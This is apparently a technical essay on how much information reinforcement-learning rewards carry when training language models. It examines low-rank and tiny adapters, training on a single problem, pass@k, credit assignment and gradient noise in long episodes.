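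Several readers pointed out that this last result is an illusion. It compares the label's information when one particular answer turns out to be right with the reward's average over success and failure. If there are only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong reveals that the other is right, so the label and the reward are equivalent. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both carry 0.47 bits on average. With more than two answers, the label carries more on average, because the right answer determines the reward but a failure doesn't identify the right answer. For the four-token model from earlier, the label carries an average of 1.76 bits, compared with 0.84 for the reward.

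Patel's conclusion also depends on how he plots the pass rate. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, the curves average 1.44 bits for the label and 0.72 for the reward, a factor of two. But Patel argues that scaling laws imply a roughly equal amount of compute for every tenfold improvement in the pass rate, so going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much compute as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A logarithmic axis gives those steps equal width. On that axis, the averages from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 are 8.3 bits for the label and 0.21 for the reward, a factor of 40. Pass rates above 0.5 take up only 6% of the axis.

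The case for the logarithmic axis is not very strong. Scaling laws describe loss, and some readers replied that the error rate is what falls predictably with compute, at least once the model is fairly good. If raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% takes as much compute as raising it from 0 to 90%, the axis should stretch the high pass rates instead. Developers also avoid the far left of Patel's chart by pretraining a model until it sometimes succeeds. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes mid-training, a stage of next-token prediction on text that resembles the target tasks, which developers use partly to raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts. The chart explains well why reinforcement learning comes last, but it reveals little about how efficient reinforcement learning is at that point.

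### What is a correct solution worth?

Patel considers only a single-token answer, without the working that leads to it. Ahmad Beirami's objection to counting bits per token covers the working too. Beirami argues that a demonstration is worth log₂(1/pass rate) bits whatever its length, which follows from the definition of surprisal.

Suppose that a model writes a particular correct solution with probability q, and that its pass rate is p. If training made the model write only correct solutions, and left their relative frequencies unchanged, the probability of this one would rise to q/p. Its surprisal would fall by

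log₂(q/p) − log₂ q = log₂(1/p)

The length of the solution affects q, but q cancels out. If a 10,000-token solution has an average surprisal of 0.5 bits per token, its total surprisal is 5,000 bits. At a pass rate of 0.001, about 10 of those bits distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The rest specify which of the many correct solutions this is, including its exact wording.

Counted this way, the gap between a demonstration and a reward depends only on the pass rate:

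| Pass rate | Bits from a demonstration | Average bits from a reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 | 870 |

The demonstration's advantage disappears if the model has to find it by sampling. At a pass rate of 0.001, finding one success takes 1,000 attempts on average, so the demonstration's 10 bits come to 0.01 bits per attempt, about the same as the reward provides. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the search uses 10 million tokens. Training on a demonstration written by a person avoids this search only because the person has already found a solution.

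Beirami's count suits a developer who wants a model to succeed at one kind of task and already gets a reasonable pass rate. In that case, the gap shrinks from a factor of thousands to less than ten. The count leaves out anything else the text might teach, such as a useful theorem or a method the model would almost never have tried. Those matter more in pretraining, where no single task defines success, so the reducible loss is the better measure there.

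### A gap in level is not a gap in slope

Ord also connected the bit count to how quickly reinforcement learning improves with more compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, he used OpenAI's published benchmark results to show that letting a reasoning model use 100 times as much compute when answering typically helped as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In an online version, *How well does RL scale*, he estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. He wrote that this "fits with the extreme information inefficiency of RL training".

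A reader objected that a constant gap in information per unit of compute can't explain why each further improvement takes a larger multiple of compute in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Suppose that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to reach any given level of performance. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, its curve is the pretraining curve moved four powers of ten to the right. Multiplying compute by 100 therefore brings the same improvement on either curve from the same starting performance. For reinforcement learning to need a larger multiple, the information per unit of compute would have to fall faster than it does during pretraining.

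Ord conceded that his explanation did not quite fit. The two then discussed what could make efficiency fall, and the most promising candidate was longer episodes. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the average episode grew roughly linearly from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with episodes of constant length.

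Longer episodes could account for part of Ord's result. Needing a factor of 1,000,000 instead of 100 makes the slope a third as steep as for pretraining, and longer episodes would make it half as steep. The reader's own guess was between a half and two-thirds. Developers might reduce the effect by limiting how long episodes become. The estimates on both sides rest on very few published training runs, and Epoch AI calls the data on how reinforcement learning scales thin.

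## Do trained models behave as if reinforcement learning taught them so little?

If a reward carries at most one bit, what a model learns from reinforcement learning should fit into a small number of adjustable weights, while training on text should need many more. Researchers can test this by limiting how many weights training can change.

### Low-rank adaptation

The usual way to set such a limit is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers that each turn one list of numbers (a vector) into another. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

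W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and A and B are two thin matrices that the training program adjusts. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. The adapter can then do only one thing at each matrix: measure how far the input points in one direction, and add a proportional amount of one vector to the output. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but its rank-1 adapter has only 8,192. Each further rank adds another pair of directions.

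Thinking Machines tried LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and compared them with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. They searched for the best learning rate (the step size) in each condition, and the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning.

For supervised training, they made one pass through Tulu 3, a set of instructions with responses, and part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, with lower ranks falling behind earlier, as one would expect if they were running out of capacity.

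When Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on both GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They chose Llama because Qwen's developers had pretrained their models on data that improves maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set. The learning curves for different ranks and for full fine-tuning almost coincided, and scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME were similar. Both kinds of training also taught the model to write longer solutions, in which it backtracked and checked its work.

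At one bit per attempt, the rewards in the MATH experiment carried at most 320,000 bits. If every problem has a single right answer, the ceiling is 50,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters (trainable numbers). At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the first limit and 120 times the second. Memorising text with a surprisal of 1 bit per token would fill the adapter after 6 million tokens, or 600 solutions of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million episodes, and Thinking Machines predict that LoRA could reproduce its results.

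### Replications and failures

Hugging Face repeated part of the experiment with a different model, SmolLM3-3B. According to the documentation for TRL, its open-source training library, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning's average reward over 500 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems. This supports the original result, but the run was short and the comparison covers reward during training, not scores on new problems.

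In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found that accuracy fell as adapters got larger. They trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems using adapters of different ranks, with the same training settings for each. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 76.2% at rank 16 and 73.1% at rank 64, then collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Unstable optimisation probably caused the collapse, because a shortage of capacity can't explain a failure that appears only in larger adapters. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with the same model and related data. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to a combination of batch size, length of training and learning-rate schedule.

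*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in short runs on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, higher ranks let a model's output probabilities drift further from the original model's. That may be part of why high ranks are easier to destabilise. In Kazakov and Javat's work, though, a differently structured adapter called QuanTA did better than rank 1, reaching 84.0%.

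The main evidence against very small adapters comes from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and tried more than 12 kinds of adapter. They report these average scores on maths benchmarks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.5 |
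| VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors | 40.7 |
| LoRA at rank 32 | 42.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| DoRA, a variant of LoRA | 46.6 |

Yin and colleagues report that rank-1 adapters severely limit reasoning. But their main comparison used one learning rate for every method, which probably put LoRA at a disadvantage, since Thinking Machines found that it needs a rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because DoRA did better than full fine-tuning. An adapter also had little improvement to lose, since full fine-tuning raised the plain mean of the paper's six benchmark scores only from 36.6 to 38.8. That mean is lower than the average the paper reports.

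### Thirteen parameters

Even a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, has millions of parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called TinyLoRA to train far fewer. TinyLoRA splits each frozen matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix connects them. It takes the strongest pairs (two in the main experiments) and trains only how to remix them. A few trained numbers, combined with fixed random matrices, determine the mix, and many of the model's matrices can share the same numbers. The smallest version has a single trainable parameter.

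Reinforcement learning with a 13-parameter adapter raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. A 120-parameter adapter raised it to 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The starting figure of 76% is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues list 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from another team's evaluation. If that is right, 13 parameters added only about three points on GSM8K, and the supervised runs made the model worse. The average over six benchmarks, most of them harder, leaves more room for improvement:

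| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | not reported | 43.7 | 52.8 | 59.5 |

For the 7B instruction-tuned model, training 13 parameters gave two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. The smaller model got only 29% of its improvement from 16 parameters, and the maths model also needed more parameters. The first and last columns again come from the other team, so differences in how the two teams evaluated the models could affect these percentages.

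Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold 208 bits. The GSM8K run had 7,500 problems and made four attempts at each in each of three passes. If every problem has one right answer, the marks could have supplied up to about 28,000 bits. The adapter could hold less than 1% of that, so a shortage of reward information did not limit learning on this task.

### Too little signal, or a skill already there?

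A small adapter may be enough because the reward carries little information, or because the pretrained model already has the skill and needs only a small adjustment to use it reliably. Morris and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least as a theory. They suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the weights and that only the style has to change, for example towards longer answers.

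The two explanations are compatible but account for different facts. The limited information in the reward explains why a rank-1 adapter can do as well as full fine-tuning, since neither has much to store. It doesn't explain why both end up good at maths. A model that couldn't already do maths would get even less information from its rewards and would stay bad at maths at any rank.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, describes a toy experiment on models with no prior knowledge. In 60 runs, small neural networks had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The networks were shown the number in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning they received only a signal of whether their guess was right.

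| N | Episodes, supervised | Episodes, right-or-wrong reward | Ratio | Ratio predicted from bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | 65 | 82 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | 300 | 430 |

The last column divides the information in the answer, log₂ N bits, by the entropy of a reward at a pass rate of 1/N. The match is fairly good for such a simple calculation. The blog post counts the reward as one full bit, compared with 6.6 bits for the answer at N = 100, which would predict a ratio of only 6.6. But a reward carries much less than one bit when failure is nearly certain.

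The post also fits a power law with an exponent of 0.89 to the episode counts and suggests that the network did slightly better than random search. A straight line, 7 + 1.18N, fits the three counts just as well and implies no advantage. The straight line is more plausible because a random number has no structure to discover.

A third version of the experiment rewarded guesses for being close. This reward could carry more information because it has more possible values, but the network took 7,004 episodes at N = 10 and never finished within 10,000 at the larger sizes. The post's explanation is that the network settled on guesses that earned partial credit. Whatever the cause, the potential for more information per episode didn't lead to more learning. The post's attempt to repeat the study with language models and LoRA was inconclusive, because only 3 of 120 runs converged.

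For language models, the best test is to give a tiny adapter much more feedback, which should make it fail if tiny adapters work only because rewards carry so little information. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) found that the extra feedback helped instead. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using Qwen3.5-4B with a rank-64 adapter. They then trained a TinyLoRA student, starting from the same pretrained model, on the student's own attempts, with the teacher's probabilities as feedback at every token. Over the same number of steps on maths problems, the student's reward was about 10% higher than with direct reinforcement learning using TinyLoRA.

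So a very small adapter can learn well from feedback at every token. This also suggests a different reason for the weak supervised results in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, which is that those models were trained to imitate the exact wording of solutions someone else had written. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on a model's own outputs might work differently. The student in the later study generated its own text, and its teacher had started from the same weights, so the two probably already made similar predictions for most tokens.

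Zhu, Alur and Kang also show how small the change can be. They stored each of the student's trained parameters at one of only five levels, and the student kept 84–97% of its teacher's accuracy. (That is a share of accuracy, not of the improvement.) Their aim was to prove that the model would do well on new problems. For a trained change that takes C bits to store, with m training problems and 64 attempts at each, accuracy on new problems is very unlikely to fall below accuracy on the training problems by much more than

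1.125 × √(C ln 2 ÷ 2m)

The paper reports a penalty of 7 to 8 percentage points from this term on maths, with 456,285 problems. This penalty implies that the trained change takes roughly 6,000 bits. That is too few to hold 456,000 memorised answers, so most of the improvement has to come from something that many problems share. In all four subjects tested in the paper, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy.

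The effect of the starting model supports the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and that larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. If the adapter mainly stored information from the reward, a larger model would have no obvious reason to need fewer trained parameters.

In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, the differences between models were more extreme. On the same problems, their best LoRA result was 79.3% for Qwen3-8B but 2.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3% for Apertus 8B. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that almost never succeeds also gets almost no information from its rewards, so its lack of skill can't be separated from its lack of signal.

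### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the information in the reward almost to nothing by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model made eight attempts at each copy. Nearly every problem they tried on its own worked well. The best one raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

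The model could almost solve the sail problem before training. Of its 128 attempts, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% ended in 12.8. The answer key gives 12.8, although the actual cube root is closer to 12.7. If these percentages are fair estimates of the probability the model assigned to each answer being the key's, learning that the key gives 12.8 provides log₂(1 ÷ 0.063), or about 4 bits.

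Counting one bit per attempt would be very misleading here. By step 1,540, the model had made about 1.6 million attempts, but once it had found the right answer, anyone who read a new attempt could predict its mark. Together, the marks therefore provided about four bits of information about the answer key, and none about the answers to the test problems.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model without any reward, only to spread its probabilities more evenly over possible tokens. Its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from training on a single problem, even though this training provided zero bits about any answer. Formatting partly explains this. They found that fixing the format of the model's answers accounted for much of the improvement on some problems, and for a similarly large part of the improvement from the full set.

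Training on the sail problem improved the model by more than formatting alone can explain. The model also kept improving on the benchmarks after it had mastered its one training problem. Its accuracy on the sail problem levelled off within 100 steps, but its benchmark average rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. In a run with a different training problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's written work on the training problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

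These results are strong evidence that the model already had most of the skill it showed after training. This may be less common than the results suggest, because the main model was a Qwen model specialised for maths. But Wang and colleagues also report substantial gains for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Two of the problems they tried were much less useful, and the model rarely earned any reward on either.

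*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the method beyond maths. Training on a single maths problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and a synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one. The paper also reports that training on one problem gave better results than training on larger datasets, and attributes this to the skills the problem exercises.

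### Why do a few bits work so fast?

Beren Millidge wrote the July 2026 blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* because the theory seemed to contradict what he saw in practice. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains within ten steps, in which pretraining achieves almost nothing, and can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of steps. He was also puzzled that self-imitation, in which a model trains on its own successful attempts, gave weaker results.

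He answers that the reward's few bits are all about success at the task, while most of the information in text is about things like wording. If the goal is task success, the gradients from learning the wording act as noise. A few bits about success can move a pretrained model a short distance in exactly the right direction.

Millidge thinks this also explains why older reinforcement learning was so slow. Programs that learned Atari games from scratch had to get all their knowledge of the game from rewards, whereas a person can already see and act before starting to play. Giving those programs more parameters didn't help much, because the rewards supplied too little information to train them.

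Part of the puzzle comes from comparing further training of a pretrained model with pretraining itself. Zhu, Alur and Kang's study allows a fairer comparison, because both methods started from the same student model. A teacher's feedback at every token produced higher rewards than reinforcement learning in the same number of steps. This result is consistent with Millidge's answer if most of the teacher's feedback was relevant to the task.

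His explanation of self-imitation has a more serious problem. Suppose the training program samples attempts from the current model, discards the wrong ones and takes one step of next-token prediction on the rest. This procedure is exactly REINFORCE with a baseline of zero, and the choice of baseline doesn't affect the expected update.

In the four-token model from earlier, 14 is the right answer and comes up one time in five. Imitating it moves its score by 0.8, so the expected change per attempt is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With a baseline of 0.2, right attempts contribute an average of 0.128 and wrong ones contribute 0.032, for the same total of 0.16. Both methods sum gradients from every token, and the effects of wording unrelated to success cancel out on average. So extra information about wording can't be what makes the first step of self-imitation worse.

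The methods diverge later if the program keeps training on a fixed collection of successes, because the model has changed since it wrote them. Irrelevant wording then stops cancelling out, and the model can lower its loss by memorising particular solutions. Imitating only successes also makes the update noisier, because the failures can't help cancel chance features of the successful attempts.

*DeepSeekMath* reports results that fit this account. Imitating right answers worked better when they were sampled from the current model throughout training than when they were sampled once from the starting model, and the difference appeared mainly in the later stages. GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers, did better than both. So sampling from the current model and learning from wrong answers both seem to matter.

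Millidge's argument works better when a model imitates other people's solutions. Morris and colleagues make a similar case. In reinforcement learning, helpful features are more common in rewarded attempts than in unrewarded ones, and sampling more attempts makes the difference clearer. A single written solution has no failed attempt to compare it with, so the model has to treat the solution's reasoning and phrasing alike.

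Even so, the relevance of the reward can't explain why training on the sail problem improved performance on hundreds of others, because the reward's four bits concerned only the answer to that one problem. The useful content was in the model's own attempts. The rewards only selected among them, and the features that successful attempts shared, such as a readable format or careful working, happened to help on other problems too.

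### Where does the cost show up?

Ord explains the apparent contradiction by arguing that the scarcity of information makes the gains from reinforcement learning narrow. Next-token prediction on the whole internet improves thousands of skills at once, while rewards for a few kinds of task mainly improve performance on those tasks. Millidge agrees that the gains are narrow, but adds that pretraining may not generalise any further, and may only seem to because its text covers so much.

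The one-example experiments seem to go against this, since training on a single maths problem improved performance in other subjects. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 48.0% before training and 52.0% after training on the sail problem. Training on a different single problem raised the score to 55.8%. But training on the 1,209-problem set lowered it to 42.2%, despite similar gains in maths. General habits, such as finishing an answer in the right format, may transfer to other subjects, while further practice on one subject doesn't. The experiments used small models and few runs, so they are weak evidence about how broad a frontier model's abilities are.

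Patel thinks reinforcement learning works well only once the pass rate is reasonable, and the experiments support him more directly. Wang and colleagues' two least useful training problems were hard for the model to get right, Kazakov and Javat's weaker models stayed near zero, and the number of guesses the toy networks needed grew in proportion to the number of possible answers. Ord and Patel could both be right, because developers can raise the pass rate on a task by preparing a model specifically for it, which doesn't help with other tasks.

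### Does reinforcement learning create new skills?

Reinforcement learning elicits a skill when it makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, and creates one when the trained model can do something the original couldn't. Lambert describes elicitation as the usual effect, often achieved after hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems.

Higher accuracy doesn't show whether training gave a model new capabilities or elicited ones it already had. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set on 10% of attempts, and training raises this to 90%. With 32 attempts per problem, the original model would have solved about 97% of them at least once. Zhu, Alur and Kang's bounds show that the trained model's higher accuracy extends to new problems. They conclude that training gave the model new capabilities, but elicitation could also produce this result.

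A better test is pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer across many attempts correct more often, but did not improve pass@k. It concluded that training had made right answers more likely without adding fundamental capability.

Yin and colleagues also report the proportion of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, which can serve as a second test. Across four competitions with 130 problems in total, it corresponds to 76 problems before reinforcement learning, 80 after full fine-tuning, 77 with LoRA and 86 with DoRA. Full fine-tuning solved six fewer problems than the original model on the 2024 AIME but five more on HMMT. Changes of this size could easily be due to chance, because a model with a 3% pass rate on a problem has a 38% chance of missing it in all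 32 attempts. The results for full fine-tuning and LoRA are close to what elicitation would produce, while DoRA's could reflect some new ability.

Failure in 32 attempts, or even 1,000, doesn't prove that a skill is absent. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so a model could in principle produce any solution by chance. Whether reinforcement learning elicited a skill or created it therefore depends partly on how many failed attempts beforehand are enough to count the skill as absent.

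Training can also build a new skill in stages. Suppose a solution needs four unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The model would produce the whole solution once in a trillion attempts, so rewarding only complete solutions would teach it almost nothing. If easier tasks rewarded one step at a time, the model could find each step in about 1,000 attempts and learn it reliably before moving on to the next. The four steps would require only about 40 bits of information in total, ten for each. Each stage would look like elicitation, but the final skill would be effectively new. These experiments don't rule this out, since they mostly train models on maths that the models can already partly do.

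## How well can one reward tell which tokens earned it?

Credit assignment means working out which parts of an attempt caused its result. When the only reward comes at the end, a basic policy-gradient method computes one advantage for the whole episode and multiplies every token's gradient by it, without assigning credit separately within the episode. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows that the update is the same whether one treats the whole answer as a single action or each token as a separate one.

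If an attempt contains a useful substitution and a pointless detour, rewarding a right answer makes both more likely, and penalizing a wrong answer makes both less likely. *RISE* (2026) calls this a credit assignment bottleneck, because the gradient from one attempt doesn't separate helpful steps from irrelevant or harmful ones. Over many attempts, though, the increases and decreases in the detour's probability tend to cancel out. Methods that score individual tokens, such as *SAEPO* (2026), try to separate useful steps from detours in fewer attempts.

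### How many tokens matter?

Even when every token gets the same advantage, the gradient is tiny for tokens the model was almost certain to write, so most of the update comes from the less predictable ones.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan et al., 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on MATH problems. Given the same preceding text, the trained model's most likely token differed from the original's at only 1–4% of positions. The original model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high at those positions as at the others. At that rate, training would change the most likely token at 100 to 400 positions in a 10,000-token solution.

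Akgül and colleagues then let the original model write, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which was inevitable because both models always picked their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement recreates the trained model's text. The paper takes the match as evidence that those few tokens cause the whole improvement, but another test is more informative. Replacing tokens only where the original model's entropy was above a threshold matched the trained model for one pair of models, came close for another and gave substantial improvements for the other two. So most of the useful changes do seem to happen where the original model is uncertain, at least in maths.

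### Signal and noise in 1,000 choices

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how well a sample of episodes reveals the true gradient, the one that training would get by averaging over endless attempts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, define it as

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the true gradient)² ÷ average of (distance between the estimate and the true gradient)²

Averaging over N independent episodes divides the noise term by N, so it multiplies the ratio by N. At a ratio of 1, the signal and the noise are equally large. (The limit given earlier, the square root of the pass rate, was for an unsquared ratio.)

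Suppose an episode consists of 1,000 independent choices between A and B, and the model picks each option half the time. Only one choice affects the success rate, which is 60% if the model picks A there and 40% if it picks B. Each choice has its own weight, and the gradient of log p is +0.5 if the model picks A and −0.5 if it picks B. With the overall success rate of 50% as the baseline, the advantage is +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. Every episode therefore pushes every weight by 0.25, towards either A or B.

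- **The decisive choice.** A success with A and a failure with B both push towards A, and one or the other happens in 60% of episodes. The average push is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, and its variance is 0.25² − 0.05² = 0.06. The signal equals the noise when 0.05² = 0.06 ÷ N, which gives N = 24, or about 25 episodes.
- **All 1,000 choices.** The other 999 have an average push of zero, but each has a variance of 0.0625. The total variance is about 62.5, so the signal equals the noise after 62.5 ÷ 0.05² = 25,000 episodes.

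After 25 episodes, the decisive choice has an 85% chance of having moved towards A. But more than 400 of the irrelevant choices will have moved at least as far as the decisive one does on average, some towards A and some towards B. If someone labelled the correct option instead, next-token prediction would push the decisive weight by 0.5 towards A every time, so one episode would show the direction, and with labels for all 1,000 choices it would show all 1,000 directions.

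The relevant number could be 25 or 25,000, depending on how much the irrelevant pushes interfere. Here they do no harm, because each choice has its own weight and 999 of the choices don't affect the result. In a language model, all the tokens share the same weights, so a random push from one token can change the probabilities of others. For a real model, the number is probably somewhere between 25 and 25,000.

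The example also shows that a reward with a full bit of entropy can carry much less than a bit of useful information. Each mark is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, and someone who knew which choice mattered and what the model had picked there would still have 0.97 bits of uncertainty about it. Those 0.97 bits are the equivalent of irreducible loss in next-token prediction, and only the other 0.03 bits concern the decisive choice. Identifying that choice among 1,000, and the better of its two options, takes log₂ 2,000 or about 11 bits, so even an ideal learner would need nearly 400 episodes.

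The ratio is hard to measure in real training. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) estimates it from eight responses per question, using the squared length of their average gradient as the signal. But the average of eight noisy gradients has a squared length of about an eighth of the noise even when there is no signal. In the 1,000-choice example, this method would give about 0.125 for a single episode, when the true ratio is 0.00004.

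### Longer episodes

In his errata, Jang corrects his claim on a podcast that treating each token as an action makes the variance grow with the square of the length. He explains that the variance depends on the number of tokens and how their contributions to the update are correlated. For T tokens, the variance of the update consists of T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances, which measure how much pairs of contributions tend to move together. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 50 million pairs. The variance grows in proportion to T if the contributions are uncorrelated, but can grow as fast as T² if they are all positively correlated.

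In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) found linear growth when they had Qwen2.5-7B answer one maths question 128 times and measured how far each response's gradient was from the average. They measured this for only a few matrices in the last layer, and their theoretical explanation leaves out the covariances.

For pass-or-fail rewards, there is good reason to expect linear growth. Whatever the model has written so far, the gradient of log p for its next token averages to zero over the tokens it might sample. Gradients at different positions are therefore uncorrelated before they are multiplied by the advantage, and the average squared length of their sum grows only as fast as the number of tokens. Multiplying by the advantage can introduce correlations, but it can't make the sum longer because the advantage is between −1 and 1. Quadratic growth would therefore require individual tokens'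 gradients to get larger in longer episodes, or the advantages to grow. Growth could also be quadratic if a slightly different version of the model had written the attempts, because the gradients would no longer average to zero and small errors could add up across thousands of tokens.

Even linear growth requires much more training. If an episode has 10,000 choices instead of 1,000, and still only one that matters, the signal equals the total noise after 250,000 episodes instead of 25,000. Each episode is also ten times as long, so the model has to write 100 times as many tokens.

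Longer episodes may contain more decisive choices, but this helps only up to a point, because their effects have to share one pass rate. For T independent fifty-fifty choices and an overall pass rate of 50%, the number of episodes needed is roughly

T ÷ sum of (effect of each choice on the pass rate)²

With 1,000 choices and a single effect of 0.2, this gives 1,000 ÷ 0.04 = 25,000 episodes. The sum of the squared effects can't exceed 1, so the number of episodes can't be much less than the number of choices.

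He and colleagues reduce the noise by giving longer attempts less weight. On CountDown, a number puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way took 375 steps to reach the accuracy that the standard method reached after 1,000. They call the method unbiased, but this assumes that attempts of every length have the same expected gradient. That could easily be false if, for example, a model tends to write longer attempts when it can't find a solution.

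### Step size

Suk and Duan show that training on long episodes can fail even without noise, when every update points in exactly the right direction. Changing a weight changes the probability of every token, and these changes add up over a long attempt, so a step that would be safe for a short answer can overshoot. They prove that training improves the pass rate if the step size is below a threshold that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/length. All else being equal, an answer ten times as long therefore needs a step about a tenth as large. They also construct a problem in which a step size well above the threshold drives the pass rate down to zero. GRPO in its standard form divides each attempt's gradient by the attempt's length, which may explain why it is relatively stable.

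Suk and Duan's threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/length, rather than the 1/length² a cruder analysis would give, because the gradient of each new token averages zero, which also limits the variance. Their proof assumes limits on the size of each token's gradient, on how quickly it changes as the weights move and on the length of the attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of maths problems, and accuracy rose with the total amount of correctly directed movement, as the theory predicts. Those runs didn't test the 1/length rule, which would require varying the step size and length separately.

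### Noise near the end of training

*Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, ICML 2026) calculates the inverse ratio, noise divided by signal, for problems simple enough to solve exactly. In these problems, a controller repeatedly pushes a moving object, for example to bring it to rest, and adds some random variation to each push. The noise-to-signal ratio usually rose as the controller approached the best policy. In one system, a single bad update near the optimum could ruin the controller. A larger batch delayed the collapse and exact gradients prevented it, so sampling noise was the cause.

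They also found that, as episodes got longer, the variance stayed bounded in stable systems, where the effects of a push die away, but grew exponentially in unstable ones. Their exact results cover linear and polynomial systems with Gaussian (bell-curve) variation in the actions. The experiments included simulated walking robots but no language models.

Part of their explanation doesn't carry over to language models. As a Gaussian policy becomes less random, the gradient of its log-probability gets larger, while for a softmax policy the gradient of a nearly certain token's log-probability gets smaller. The signal-to-noise ratio can still get worse. In the 1,000-choice example, if the model already picks A 99% of the time at the decisive choice, it takes about 700 episodes, not 25, for that choice's signal to equal its own noise. The model picks B only once in 100 episodes, so there are few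 chances to compare the two.

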